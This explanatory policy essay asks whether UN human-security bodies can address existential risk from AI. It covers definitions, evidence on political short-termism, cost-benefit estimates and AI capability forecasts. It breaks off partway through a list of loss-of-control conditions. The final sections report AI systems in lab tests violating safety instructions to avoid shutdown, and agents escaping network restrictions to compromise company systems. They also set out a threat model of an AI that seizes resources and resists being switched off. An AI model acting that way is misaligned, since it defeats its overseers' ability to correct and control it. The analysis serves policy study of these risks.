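# Can human-security institutions handle existential risk from AI, or is a dedicated long-term unit needed?

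## What are human security and existential risk?

Human security is an approach to security policy that focuses on protecting people's survival, livelihood and dignity rather than the state. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) brought the term into general use in 1994. Existential risk, a newer term from a different literature, refers to a risk of human extinction, or of a collapse or loss of control from which humanity could never recover. Researchers who study such risks count advanced artificial intelligence (AI) among the possible causes.

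The UN has a few human-security bodies, chiefly the Human Security Unit, the UN Trust Fund for Human Security and UNDP's human-security work. Human extinction would end the security of everyone they serve, which seems a good reason for them to work on preventing it. But they usually work on hunger, displacement, disease and violence, and some advocates argue that these crises will keep crowding out a threat that has never happened. These advocates want a dedicated unit inside the human-security bodies or a separate international office. Judging those proposals requires clarity about what human security and existential risk each cover, because the people who framed human security in 1994 did so partly by shifting attention away from global catastrophe.

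### From the security of states to the security of people

During the Cold War, governments mostly used "security" to mean defending territory, protecting the national interest abroad and avoiding nuclear war. The economist Mahbub ul Haq, who had launched UNDP's Human Development Reports, thought this left out most of what makes people unsafe. In the *Human Development Report 1994*, his team tied security to people instead of territory, and to development instead of arms. They defined human security as safety from chronic threats such as hunger, disease and repression, and protection from "sudden and hurtful disruptions in the patterns of daily life" (quoted in Gómez and Gasper, 2022, *The Position of Crisis in Human Development Processes and Thinking*).

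The Cold War was over, and military spending in industrialised countries had fallen by 15 percent between 1987 and 1991. Haq's team wanted governments to put the savings into development. They opened the report's second chapter, the United Nations' *New dimensions of human security*, with Einstein's warning that humanity would need a new manner of thinking to survive atomic energy. Humanity had passed that first test, they wrote, and now needed to move "from nuclear security to human security". They thought most people's insecurity came more from worries about food, work and crime than from "the dread of a cataclysmic world event". UNDP's *New threats to human security in the Anthropocene* (2022) reprints that line in its history of the concept. Haq's team also considered worldwide dangers, and proposed a UN Economic Security Council to review threats to human security across the globe, but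 they took everyday life as their measure of safety.

They sorted the threats into seven categories:

- **Economic security:** a basic livelihood, from work or from a dependable social safety net.
- **Food security:** the ability to reach and afford basic food.
- **Health security:** access to personal healthcare and to public health protection.
- **Environmental security:** safety from natural disasters, and from the scarcity that follows environmental damage.
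- **Personal security:** physical safety from war, crime, domestic violence and other abuse.
- **Community security:** safety from ethnic conflict and from oppressive practices within a community.
- **Political security:** freedom from state oppression and human rights abuses.

These headings match how governments divide work among ministries, which helped the idea spread. Gasper (2020), in *Human Security*, describes the list as a checklist of values under threat, and warns that it is "conveniently and dangerously close to existing bureaucratic divisions". A catastrophe that struck all seven values at once would not fit clearly under any one heading, although the scheme does not exclude it.

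The next major definition came from the Commission on Human Security, an independent body initiated by the Japanese government and co-chaired by Sadako Ogata, a former UN High Commissioner for Refugees, and the economist Amartya Sen. *Human Security Now* (2003), the commission's report, defined the aim as protecting "the vital core of all human lives" in ways that enlarge people's freedom and fulfilment. The vital core is a set of elementary rights and freedoms, which the commissioners declined to itemise because people in different societies consider different things vital. To count, a threat must be both "critical", meaning severe, and "pervasive", meaning widespread. The report combined protection, which shields people from dangers beyond their control, with empowerment, which equips them to act for themselves. In 2012, the UN General Assembly agreed on a common understanding along similar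 lines in resolution 66/290.

Extinction would be severe and widespread. But the definition doesn't include probability, so it doesn't help weigh a small chance of extinction against the near certainty of a famine somewhere next year.

Whether existential risk falls within human security depends largely on which definition an institution adopts, and the definition has been disputed from the start. Critics complain that a broad definition makes it impossible to set priorities. The *Human Security Report* confined itself to violence partly for this reason, and noted that several annual reports already covered poverty and disease. *The Idea of Human Security* (Gasper, 2010) sets out a range of definitions. The narrowest, from the political scientists MacFarlane and Khong, counts only threats to physical survival from intentional, organised violence. Gasper objects that this excludes climate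 change, because nobody intends the harm. It would also exclude an AI disaster that nobody intended. In the broadest definition, "human" means the species as well as the individual, and some writers have built on this to propose "existential security", a policy of protecting humanity itself.

### Existential risk and global catastrophic risk

Most later definitions of existential risk derive from the one in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002). It defines an existential risk as one where an adverse outcome would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second half covers futures in which people survive but can never regain what they lost.

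A global catastrophic risk is a risk of severe harm worldwide, whether or not humanity could recover. Every existential risk is also a global catastrophic risk, but most global catastrophes would not be existential. Bostrom's example of a recoverable catastrophe is a world war fought with conventional weapons, which could kill tens of millions of people and wipe out particular communities but still leave humanity able to rebuild. An asteroid impact that left no survivors would be existential.

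In the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, the US Congress defined existential risk more narrowly than Bostrom does, as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction" (quoted in Pielke, *Global Existential Risks*). This definition leaves out catastrophes that humanity survives but never recovers from. If people lived on indefinitely under an AI system that they could neither direct nor remove, Bostrom would call this an existential catastrophe, but under the Act it would be only a global catastrophe. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (2015) saw some merit in the narrower usage, since everyone understands "extinction risk" and "existential risk" is jargon. Nurse's *Human Security and Existential Threats*, one of the few articles to connect human security with existential risk, takes a position in between. Nurse defines a threat as existential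 if it could eliminate humanity, or reduce it so far that civilisation could not recover for millions of years. The choice of definition determines whether a new office's mandate would cover permanent loss of control over AI.

Many hazards could fall into either category. Nurse writes that an exchange of 4,000 nuclear weapons could kill billions of people and leave survivors unable to grow food for four or five years. Whether that counts as existential depends on what the survivors could do afterwards, which nobody knows. This is one reason to study the two kinds of risk together, as Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) did in the assessment that the 2022 Act required. A U.S. Senate bill also grouped them together, listing pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, supervolcanoes, abrupt climate change and emerging technologies as examples.

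### Loss of control over AI

AI appears in both literatures, though in different forms. Many of its harms fit easily into the seven categories of human security. A biased automated decision about a loan or a welfare payment threatens someone's economic security, and police use of facial recognition can threaten political security. These harms affect particular people, who can complain, sue or vote.

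Loss of control, in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, is the hardest test for the institutions. Its severity varies widely. An AI agent might leave the computer environment its operators had set for it and be shut down within the hour, with little or no lasting harm. For loss of control to become an existential catastrophe, the system would have to pursue aims its operators do not share, be skilled enough to obtain computing power, money or access they never granted, and withstand attempts to switch it off. It would also have to keep this up against the combined efforts of governments and companies until people could no longer reverse the situation. Prevention could work at each step, and people who disagree about the danger often disagree about how hard one of these steps would be.

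### A drought and an escaped AI system

Two cases illustrate the difference between human security and existential risk. In the first, drought ruins the harvest in a single farming district and several thousand families leave their land. In the second, an AI system escapes its operators' control, spreads through computer networks worldwide, and nobody regains control of it.

A drought harms identifiable people, and it harms them unequally. A family with savings or a relative in the city may get through the year, while landless labourers next door go hungry. Human-security analysis grew out of Sen's research on famine, which examined what each person could obtain given their income, legal position and social ties. It is well suited to finding out who is in danger and why. An AI system beyond anyone's control would threaten everyone alive and future generations. If it caused extinction, the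 differences between households that this analysis mainly detects would hardly matter.

Droughts and other disasters also recur often enough for officials to keep statistics on them. UNDP counted about 360 climate- and weather-related disasters a year in the 2010s, up from around 100 a year in the 1980s, and reported that natural hazards displaced 31 million people in 2020. Agencies can use such figures to set budgets. A worldwide, irreversible loss of control over AI has never occurred, so any estimate of its likelihood must rest on argument and on smaller incidents. Humanity's survival so far offers little reassurance, because nobody would be here to record an extinction.

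After a bad drought, officials can change the seed they distribute, build up grain stores and improve the warning system before the next one. Survivors can learn even from a global catastrophe. UNDP put the excess deaths of the Covid-19 pandemic at more than 10 million for 2020 and 2021, and the responses it listed in 2022 included a review of the international health regulations and a new fund for pandemics. Extinction rules this out. LessWrong's *Existential risk* page points out that people by definition cannot live through it and so "cannot learn from our mistakes". If people survived a permanent loss of control, they might understand the error but lack the power to correct it. People can still learn a good deal beforehand from smaller failures, provided that these resemble the large one.

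The last difference is who could prevent the harm. In the district, farmers, local officials, the national government and relief agencies could all do so. Empowerment makes sense there because residents can store food, move their animals or press for a new well. Only a few organisations could directly prevent the AI catastrophe, mainly the companies that build the most capable systems, the governments with authority over them and the suppliers of advanced computer chips. The people of the district would share the danger but could do almost nothing to reduce it, apart from using whatever influence they have on their own government's diplomacy.

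These two cases are at opposite ends of a range, and human-security bodies already work on problems between them. UNDP estimated that higher temperatures could kill around 40 million people by the end of the century even with moderate cuts in emissions. Haq's team also described human security as universal and better served by early prevention than by later intervention. These bodies' work can therefore include threats that are global and slow to arrive. The AI case differs because it has no precedent and there may be no second attempt.

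### Four possible arrangements

Governments that wanted an institution to deal with such threats could choose among four broad arrangements.

| Arrangement | What it would be | Threats in its remit |
|---|---|---|
| Existing human-security bodies as they are | The present UN bodies, with their present staff and mandates, take up AI catastrophe alongside their other work | All threats to people's survival, livelihood and dignity |
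| A dedicated unit inside them | A standing team within an existing institution, with no other task | Long-horizon threats to human survival, AI included |
| A separate office | A new international body with its own mandate, head and budget | All existential risks, AI included |
| An AI-specific body | A scientific panel, a safety institute or an AI agency | AI alone, from everyday harms to loss of control |

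A dedicated unit and a separate office could cover much the same threats, but they differ in independence. The head of the host institution could reassign a unit's staff or cut its budget, whereas a separate office would answer to the governments that created it. The AI-specific row includes bodies with quite different powers. A scientific panel assesses evidence, a safety institute tests AI systems, and an agency might inspect companies or license their products, depending on what governments agreed to. Governments could also adopt more than one arrangement, though the bodies would compete for the same specialists, money and diplomatic attention.

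## Does short-term politics crowd out long-term catastrophic threats?

Advocates of a dedicated unit or a separate office expect existing bodies to neglect threats to human survival, even if their mandates cover them, because a more immediate crisis will always come first. They blame short-termism, the tendency to give future harms and benefits too little weight because of how politics rewards decision-makers. Day (2024) makes this argument from within the UN system in *The Summit of the Future*, a note for the United Nations University. Day writes that people favour the present, judge risks by what they have lived through, and behave "like a firefighter with a single hose" when crises multiply.

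Day offers this as a diagnosis but does not measure it. The argument combines several mechanisms. Office-holders may serve terms too short to benefit from prevention, and voters may reward disaster relief more than prevention. Memories of rare disasters may fade, new crises may fill the agenda, and each country may wait for others to pay. These problems need different remedies. For example, a permanent office might preserve knowledge of past disasters after the public has lost interest, but it could not make a reluctant government pay for a global programme.

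### Short terms and rare disasters

Suppose a disaster has a 1 percent chance of striking in any given year. This is a realistic figure, since Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, put the historical rate of pandemics as damaging as Covid-19 at about one a century. The chance that the disaster strikes during a four-year term is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9 percent.

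If a president pays for a programme that halves the yearly hazard, the chance of a disaster during the term falls to about 2 percent. In 96 terms out of 100, nothing would have happened anyway. In two, the programme prevents a disaster that nobody sees, and in the other two the disaster strikes regardless and the president takes the blame. Over a century, though, a 1 percent yearly hazard adds up to a 63 percent chance of at least one disaster, even if each of 25 successive presidents could find the risk during a single term small enough to ignore.

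The arithmetic explains why office-holders get little credit for prevention, but it doesn't prove that they care only about credit. Their budgets are ambiguous evidence of their motives. Shulman and Thornley note that an early version of President Biden's Build Back Better Act contained $2.7 billion for pandemic prevention. Congress dropped the money when the bill became the Inflation Reduction Act in 2022, while Covid-19 was still spreading. That looks like short-termism, although legislators cut many other things from the same bill.

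### Relief, prevention and votes

The best-known evidence on what voters reward is Healy and Malhotra's *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), which matched federal disaster spending in about 3,100 US counties with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. It compared each county with itself over time, so that the county's usual loyalties would not distort the result, and removed nationwide swings. Where relief spending rose from $1 to $10 a head, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000 of relief. Spending on preparedness, such as flood control, had no detectable effect on votes.

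Federal spending followed the same pattern. Between 1985 and 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar of preparedness prevented about $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in the long run. These are averages for the projects that officials chose to fund, and additional projects would probably have saved somewhat less per dollar.

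Healy and Malhotra also tested several explanations. If voters noticed only what happened just before an election, spending in the final year should have had a larger effect than spending over three years. The effects were about the same, so the timing of elections explains little. Bigger and more visible preparedness projects won no more votes than small ones. Votes depended on who received the money. Direct payments to individuals, such as compensation for lost crops, won votes, but collective relief, such as clearing debris, did not. Only 0.4 percent of preparedness spending goes to individuals. Work to prevent a pandemic or an AI catastrophe would also be collective, so on this evidence it would win few votes even from people who cared a great deal about the future.

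However, election results don't show what voters want if voters never hear about the spending. For *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) used a 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, of whom 69 percent wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief and 20 percent wanted the reverse. Before the survey mentioned either, 30 percent brought up prevention in their own words and 33 percent brought up relief. Respondents also rated imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for one or the other. Spending more on prevention increased support for a governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief.

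People may present themselves favorably in surveys, so Gilens and colleagues also examined eleven referendums since 1990 in which state legislatures asked voters to approve measures solely for disaster preparedness. Voters approved 82 percent of them, compared with 75 percent of all referendums proposed by state legislatures. The sample is small, and some of the votes took place soon after a disaster.

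The two studies are compatible because Gilens and colleagues told respondents about the spending, whereas in ordinary life relief makes the news and a strengthened dam does not. Politicians seem to misread their voters too. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), who found that state legislators wrongly believed their constituents cared more about relief. If poor information is the main obstacle, a unit that published what prevention had achieved might help even without a large budget. But both studies concern disasters that Americans know well, such as floods, storms and disease, so they cannot show that voters would reward a politician for preventing something that has never happened.

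### Fading memory

Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *The Precipice* (2020), a book on existential risk, puts more weight on fading memory. He told Axios in *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* that people mostly learn by trial and error, which works only "when we can still feel the sting of the last error". Once a disaster is no longer vivid, political support for defences against the next one is hard to maintain.

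New Orleans seems to be an example of this. After Hurricane Betsy struck the city in 1965, the federal government began a larger levee programme that it expected to finish in 1978. The completion date slipped to 1991 and then to 2008, so the programme was still unfinished when Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005. Healy and Malhotra report that in late 2006, 30 percent of residents named repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 percent named hurricane protection as their top concern. These figures overstate the drop, because one survey counted people's top two priorities and the other only their first. Some residents may also have thought that the repairs had dealt with the danger.

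Gilens and colleagues offer a cleaner comparison because they asked the same questions again in 2023, when Covid-19 had receded. Support for spending more on prevention had fallen by 6.6 points and support for more relief by 3 points, but respondents still strongly preferred prevention. So interest fades, but on this evidence more slowly than Ord suggested.

A disaster elsewhere can motivate people to prepare even if they have not experienced one themselves. In January 2005 California's water department was already warning of catastrophic floods in the Central Valley. Large-scale action came only after Hurricane Katrina, when 64 percent of voters approved $4.1 billion in borrowing for flood control. Two-thirds of voters in Los Angeles County backed the measure, although most of the money would go elsewhere. For human extinction, the closest equivalents are near misses, such as the Cuban Missile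 Crisis or an AI system that briefly escapes its operators' control. A permanent office could collect and publicise these near misses without much money or formal power.

### Crises that fill the agenda

In Day's analogy, a firefighter has one hose, so water sent to one fire is lost to another. US spending after the attacks of September 11, 2001 partially tests whether government attention works this way. Healy and Malhotra found that spending on natural-disaster preparedness fell from $1.59 per person in the three years before the 2000 election to $0.53 before the 2004 election, and they suggest that priorities had shifted towards terrorism. But the government also gave large new grants to fire departments, mostly because of terrorism. With those grants included, preparedness spending doubled, from $1.75 to $3.55 per person. The total was therefore not fixed, but the new money went to the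 threat that everyone had just seen.

In *Existential Risks to Humanity Should Concern International Policymakers*, Boyd and Wilson (2020) counted 97 mentions of existential risks in documents in the UN Digital Library. Of these, 67 (69 percent) were about nuclear war. Other risks, and existential risk as a category, hardly appeared. They concluded that the UN was giving too little attention to threats such as AI, synthetic biology and supervolcanoes.

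The count shows that nuclear war dominated when UN documents discussed such dangers. It is a poor guide to how much work UN bodies were doing, because a health official can prepare for an engineered pandemic without calling it existential, and a document can mention a threat without committing anyone to spend money or make a decision. A researcher looking for crowding out would also need to compare quiet years with years of crisis, which a single total doesn't allow. The 67 mentions of nuclear war are slight evidence against the crowding-out argument, since they concern a threat to humanity that diplomats did manage to discuss.

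The count is also out of date. According to *Major UN report discusses existential risk and future generations (summary)*, the UN Secretary-General's 2021 report, *Our Common Agenda*, uses the terms "existential risk" and "long-termism", recommends regulating AI in line with shared global values, and proposes an envoy for future generations. Repeated surveys would measure attention better than word counts. The United Nations has asked more than 1,100 people in 136 countries to rate the importance of 28 global risks. If it keeps asking the same questions, researchers could check whether concern about distant threats drops when a war or famine begins.

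### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify

If people undervalue the future, one remedy is to persuade them to care more about it. Longtermists, who are particularly concerned with humanity's long-term future, often try to do this by pointing to the enormous number of people who would never live if humanity died out. Shulman and Thornley think this argument would justify extreme sacrifices today for a minuscule reduction in risk, which no democracy would accept. They instead use cost-benefit analysis, as US agencies already do for road safety and pollution.

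Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and consider three possible causes. Ord estimates the risk over the next hundred years at 5 percent from nuclear war, 3 percent from engineered pandemics and 10 percent from AI. Together these give a risk of 1 − (0.95 × 0.97 × 0.90), or about 17 percent, which is 1.85 percent a decade if the risk stays constant. Shulman and Thornley then estimate the cost of ten years of preventive measures, including prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research.

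| Step in the calculation | Figure |
|---|---|
| Cost of the measures over ten years | under $400 billion |
| Reduction in the decade's risk of a global catastrophe | 0.1 percentage points |
| Each American's chance of dying if one occurs | at least 5/9 |
| Reduction in each American's risk of death | 0.055 percentage points |
| Expected American lives saved, in a population of 330 million | 181,500 |
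| Value at $7 million per life | $1.27 trillion |
| Value after discounting at 7% a year for ten years | $646 billion |
| Part of that value (80%) that goes to Americans alive in 2025 | $517 billion |

The $7 million is a "value of a statistical life". Officials infer it from what people will pay to slightly reduce their risk of death, or what extra wages they demand to accept slightly more risk. Shulman and Thornley used the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range and the highest discount rate that agencies use. They also assumed that the government pays the full cost at the start and that the benefit arrives only at the end. Even so, the benefit to people now alive exceeds the cost. Benefits rise to more than twenty times the cost with the department's main figure of $11.8 million, a 3 percent discount rate and a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, which they consider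 a better estimate.

The estimated reduction in risk is the least supported number. Shulman and Thornley judge that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand worlds like ours, a reduction of 0.1 percentage points, but they have no data to test this against. On the cautious assumptions, the programme needs a reduction of about 0.077 points to break even for Americans now alive, so it would fail the cost-benefit test if it achieved only half of the 0.1 points.

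Of the $319.6 billion in costs that Shulman and Thornley list, about $300 billion would go on pandemics and at most $10 billion on AI. The pandemic measures can also be justified without forecasting anything unprecedented. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of another such pandemic from 1 percent to 0.8 percent is worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the measures would cost per year. There is no comparable record of losses from AI, but its share of the total is small. By the same arithmetic, $10 billion would pay for itself in benefits to Americans now alive if it lowered the decade's risk of a global catastrophe by about one chance in 50,000.

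If the calculation is even roughly right, people's ordinary concern for their own lives would justify far more government spending, even if no one cared more about distant generations. The fault would then lie mainly in institutions and incentives, and Shulman and Thornley point to both. Someone who works for a safer world bears much of the burden and receives a tiny part of the benefit, and politicians have little to gain by taking up the cause. They add that people also find it hard to grasp how likely or how large a catastrophe might be.

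Values still matter for some projects, such as a refuge where a few thousand survivors could rebuild civilisation. It would save hardly anyone now alive, so the standard calculation gives it little support. Shulman and Thornley would fund refuges according to what citizens are willing to pay for the sake of the future. Five dollars from each American would raise $1.65 billion a year. That willingness may depend on whether people have been thinking about the long term. In a survey they cite, 23 percent of respondents judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction, and the share rose to 50 percent when respondents were prompted to consider the long-term consequences.

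### Paying for a global public good

Everyone benefits when humanity survives, including countries that contributed nothing. Economists call such a benefit a public good and expect governments to underfund it, because each would rather the others paid. Day applies this argument to existential risk and cites climate negotiations as a warning.

By the calculation above, the United States is large enough to profit even if it paid for the whole programme itself, so free-riding alone cannot explain why it spends so little. A country of 5 million people that valued lives in the same way would gain a little under $10 billion from the same programme, and would never pay $400 billion for it. Some measures would be too expensive even for the United States, such as Shulman and Thornley's hypothetical one that costs $1 trillion and reduces the risk by 0.1 percentage points. On these figures, that measure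 would be worth buying only if a coalition of governments shared the cost.

Shulman and Thornley warn that companies and nations racing to build advanced AI may cut corners on safety. Money is a small part of what a country gives up by slowing down to test its systems. It may also lose ground to rivals, who share in the added safety. A longer planning horizon would not remove the incentive to cut corners. Governments would need an agreement that binds the competitors and a way to check that they comply. A dedicated unit inside a human-security body could help draft such an agreement but could not enforce it.

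### Reasons other than short-termism

Apart from elections and forgetfulness, governments may spend little on these threats partly because nobody knows how likely they are. Shulman and Thornley quote estimates of 0.02 to 0.5 percent, a twenty-five-fold range, for the yearly risk of a US-Russia nuclear war arising from a crisis like the one over Cuba. The risk from AI is even harder to estimate because, while nuclear weapons have a history, AI estimates depend on guesses about systems that developers have yet to build. Ord's 10 percent, for example, assumed an even chance of human-level AI by 2120, but Shulman and Thornley expect it sooner.

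The philosopher Huw Price replies in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the worse a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Decision-makers often have to act on rough and disputed probabilities. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. Price also considers the objection that his principle would make policymakers act on any sufficiently frightening story, however far-fetched. He accepts that the objection has some force but denies that it applies to AI, because many leading researchers think the chance of disaster is far from trivial.

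Price's principle is more convincing as a reason to investigate a threat than as a guide to dividing a budget. A government that considered the 10 percent figure worthless could still reasonably pay a small team to find a better estimate. A $400 billion programme would be harder to justify on the same grounds.

Governments may also doubt that prevention would work. Healy and Malhotra could measure what flood defences saved because floods happened repeatedly. Nobody can measure the benefits of AI safety research that way. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that experts disagree about the likely effects of their nuclear proposals. An official who declines to fund an unproven measure may care about the future as much as anyone, and better evidence would do more to change that official's mind than a longer term of office.

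The last rival explanation is moral. People who are hungry or displaced now have a strong claim on public money, and some writers think talk of extinction weakens it. Policy Horizons Canada (2023), the Canadian government's foresight body, notes in *Global Existential Risks* that some longtermists would prioritise existential threats even if this drew attention away from biodiversity and migration. Cremer and Kemp (2024) object in *Democratising Risk* that the dominant approach to studying existential risk rests on ethical assumptions that most people do not share. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* takes the perspective of the global South and criticises wealthy countries for "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering".

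Shulman and Thornley's calculation answers part of this objection, because it relies on no unusual ethics and counts only people with an ordinary interest in staying alive. But it compares catastrophe prevention with American road and pollution rules, and a human-security body faces a different choice. Suppose it counted every life in the world equally. Reducing the risk of losing 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points would save 5 million lives in expectation, at about $80,000 each. With the more hopeful reduction of 0.5 points, the cost falls to $16,000. The best health programmes in poor countries save lives for less than that, so an agency that wanted to save as many people now alive as it could on a fixed budget might reasonably choose them. This comparison weakens the case for the programme as a whole much more than the case for cheap measures, such as a small unit that studies the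 risks.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics of AI risk research argue the opposite, that concern about extinction draws attention away from present harms. A 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The UK House of Lords has warned that exaggerated fears of existential risk must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers such as cyber attacks and disinformation.

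Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested for this distraction in three online experiments with 10,800 participants, mostly in the United States, with 1,500 in the United Kingdom. One group read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second and third experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

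The headlines about extinction made participants rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they slightly increased it. Only one result supported the critics. In the second experiment, participants who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the third and largest experiment. Participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

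These results are evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry. But they cover only attitudes measured just after a brief exposure, and the critics also worry about competition for research grants, newspaper space and legislators' time. An AI specialist in a ministry who spends a month on loss of control cannot spend that month on biased welfare decisions. Nobody has run a comparable experiment on a ministry, so it is still unclear whether the critics are right about institutions.

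Distant threats seem less likely than immediate ones to hold the public's attention. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. They argue that campaigns built around extinction had not produced lasting public engagement, whereas concern rose when messages dealt with jobs, relationships and mental health. The team came from campaigning and policy organisations with a practical interest in what persuades people. They advise advocates to start from harms that people can already picture in their own lives, and those are largely the harms that human-security bodies exist to address.

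## Is advanced AI still a long-term threat?

Proposals for a unit to protect humanity's future usually group AI with asteroids and supervolcanoes as a remote danger that only a long-term institution would study. This grouping was easier to defend in 2020, when Ord assumed a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120. In late 2026, many of the people who build and test AI systems expect human-level AI within years, and a few say it could be months away.

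### How quickly AI systems are improving

Much of the evidence comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems. Its researchers give models a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and time skilled people on the same kinds of task to measure difficulty. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon may take only minutes to finish a task that takes a person two hours.

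Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update, found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The average doubling time between 2019 and 2025 was about seven months. In January, METR (2026) had already estimated a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, or 109 days on an older set of tasks. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

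If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, models would reach tasks that take a person a working month by about September 2027, and tasks that take a working year by late 2028. The trend could break before then, but measurement error would change these dates only slightly. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. A systematic error could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at the current pace that would shift the dates by only a little over four months.

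METR's tests may not resemble real work. Most of the tasks have answers that a computer can check, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* acknowledges that performance drops substantially when evaluators judge the result as a whole. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

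In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares extrapolations from METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated task horizon is 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as in Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if performance on real work improved as fast as METR's measure, it would lag by about 18 months. Naam finds the gap is widening, which would make the lag longer.

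AI may also be speeding up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. METR estimated that Anthropic's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the increase to AI's contribution to research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders cannot check the estimate properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

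### Forecasts by forecasters and founders

Ajeya Cotra is a forecaster at METR who took no part in that assessment. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounded, a "naive extrapolation" gives superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year. This assumes that nothing else holds research back. The evaluations that METR's staff rejected suggest that a lack of judgement might, since choosing what to study also requires it.

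Cotra's own record is a reason for caution about predictions of both faster and slower progress. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast was that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5.3 to 66 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) Cotra called the forecast much too conservative. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to the original forecast, although METR had changed the tasks.

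Founders of the leading laboratories also expect rapid progress. In *It's Soon*, an October 2026 report in The Free Press Journal, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind forecasts artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years. His co-founder Shane Legg provisionally estimated a 65% chance of "minimal AGI", a less demanding version, before 2028, according to Digg's November report *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*.

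These founders know about unreleased systems, but they also lead a business that benefits when investors expect rapid progress. They forecast what AI will be able to do. To forecast a catastrophe, they would also need to estimate whether a system with those abilities would pursue aims its developers did not intend, and whether people could stop it.

### What the UN's scientific panel found

In July 2026, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts that the General Assembly established the year before, published a preliminary report. The panel found that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems were lacking. It saw "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions", and reported that AI systems in laboratory tests had violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down.

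The panel's outline of AI's future puts self-improving agents in the "long-term" stage but gives no dates for any stage. The panel's report also notes that developers reportedly use AI to generate 75 percent of their new code, and that some forecasters expect this to accelerate progress. "Long-term" here seems to mean that a development comes after others, so self-improving agents could still arrive soon.

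In September the panel published *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief on an incident at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. According to the brief, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got past network restrictions between May and July 2026. They compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps.

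In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the panel's announcement of the brief, its co-chair Yoshua Bengio named three conditions that could lead to loss of control:

- **A misaligned goal:** the system pursues something its operators did not intend.
- **The capability to pursue it:** the system has the skill to act on that goal.
- **An environment that allows it:** the surrounding safeguards leave it room to do so.

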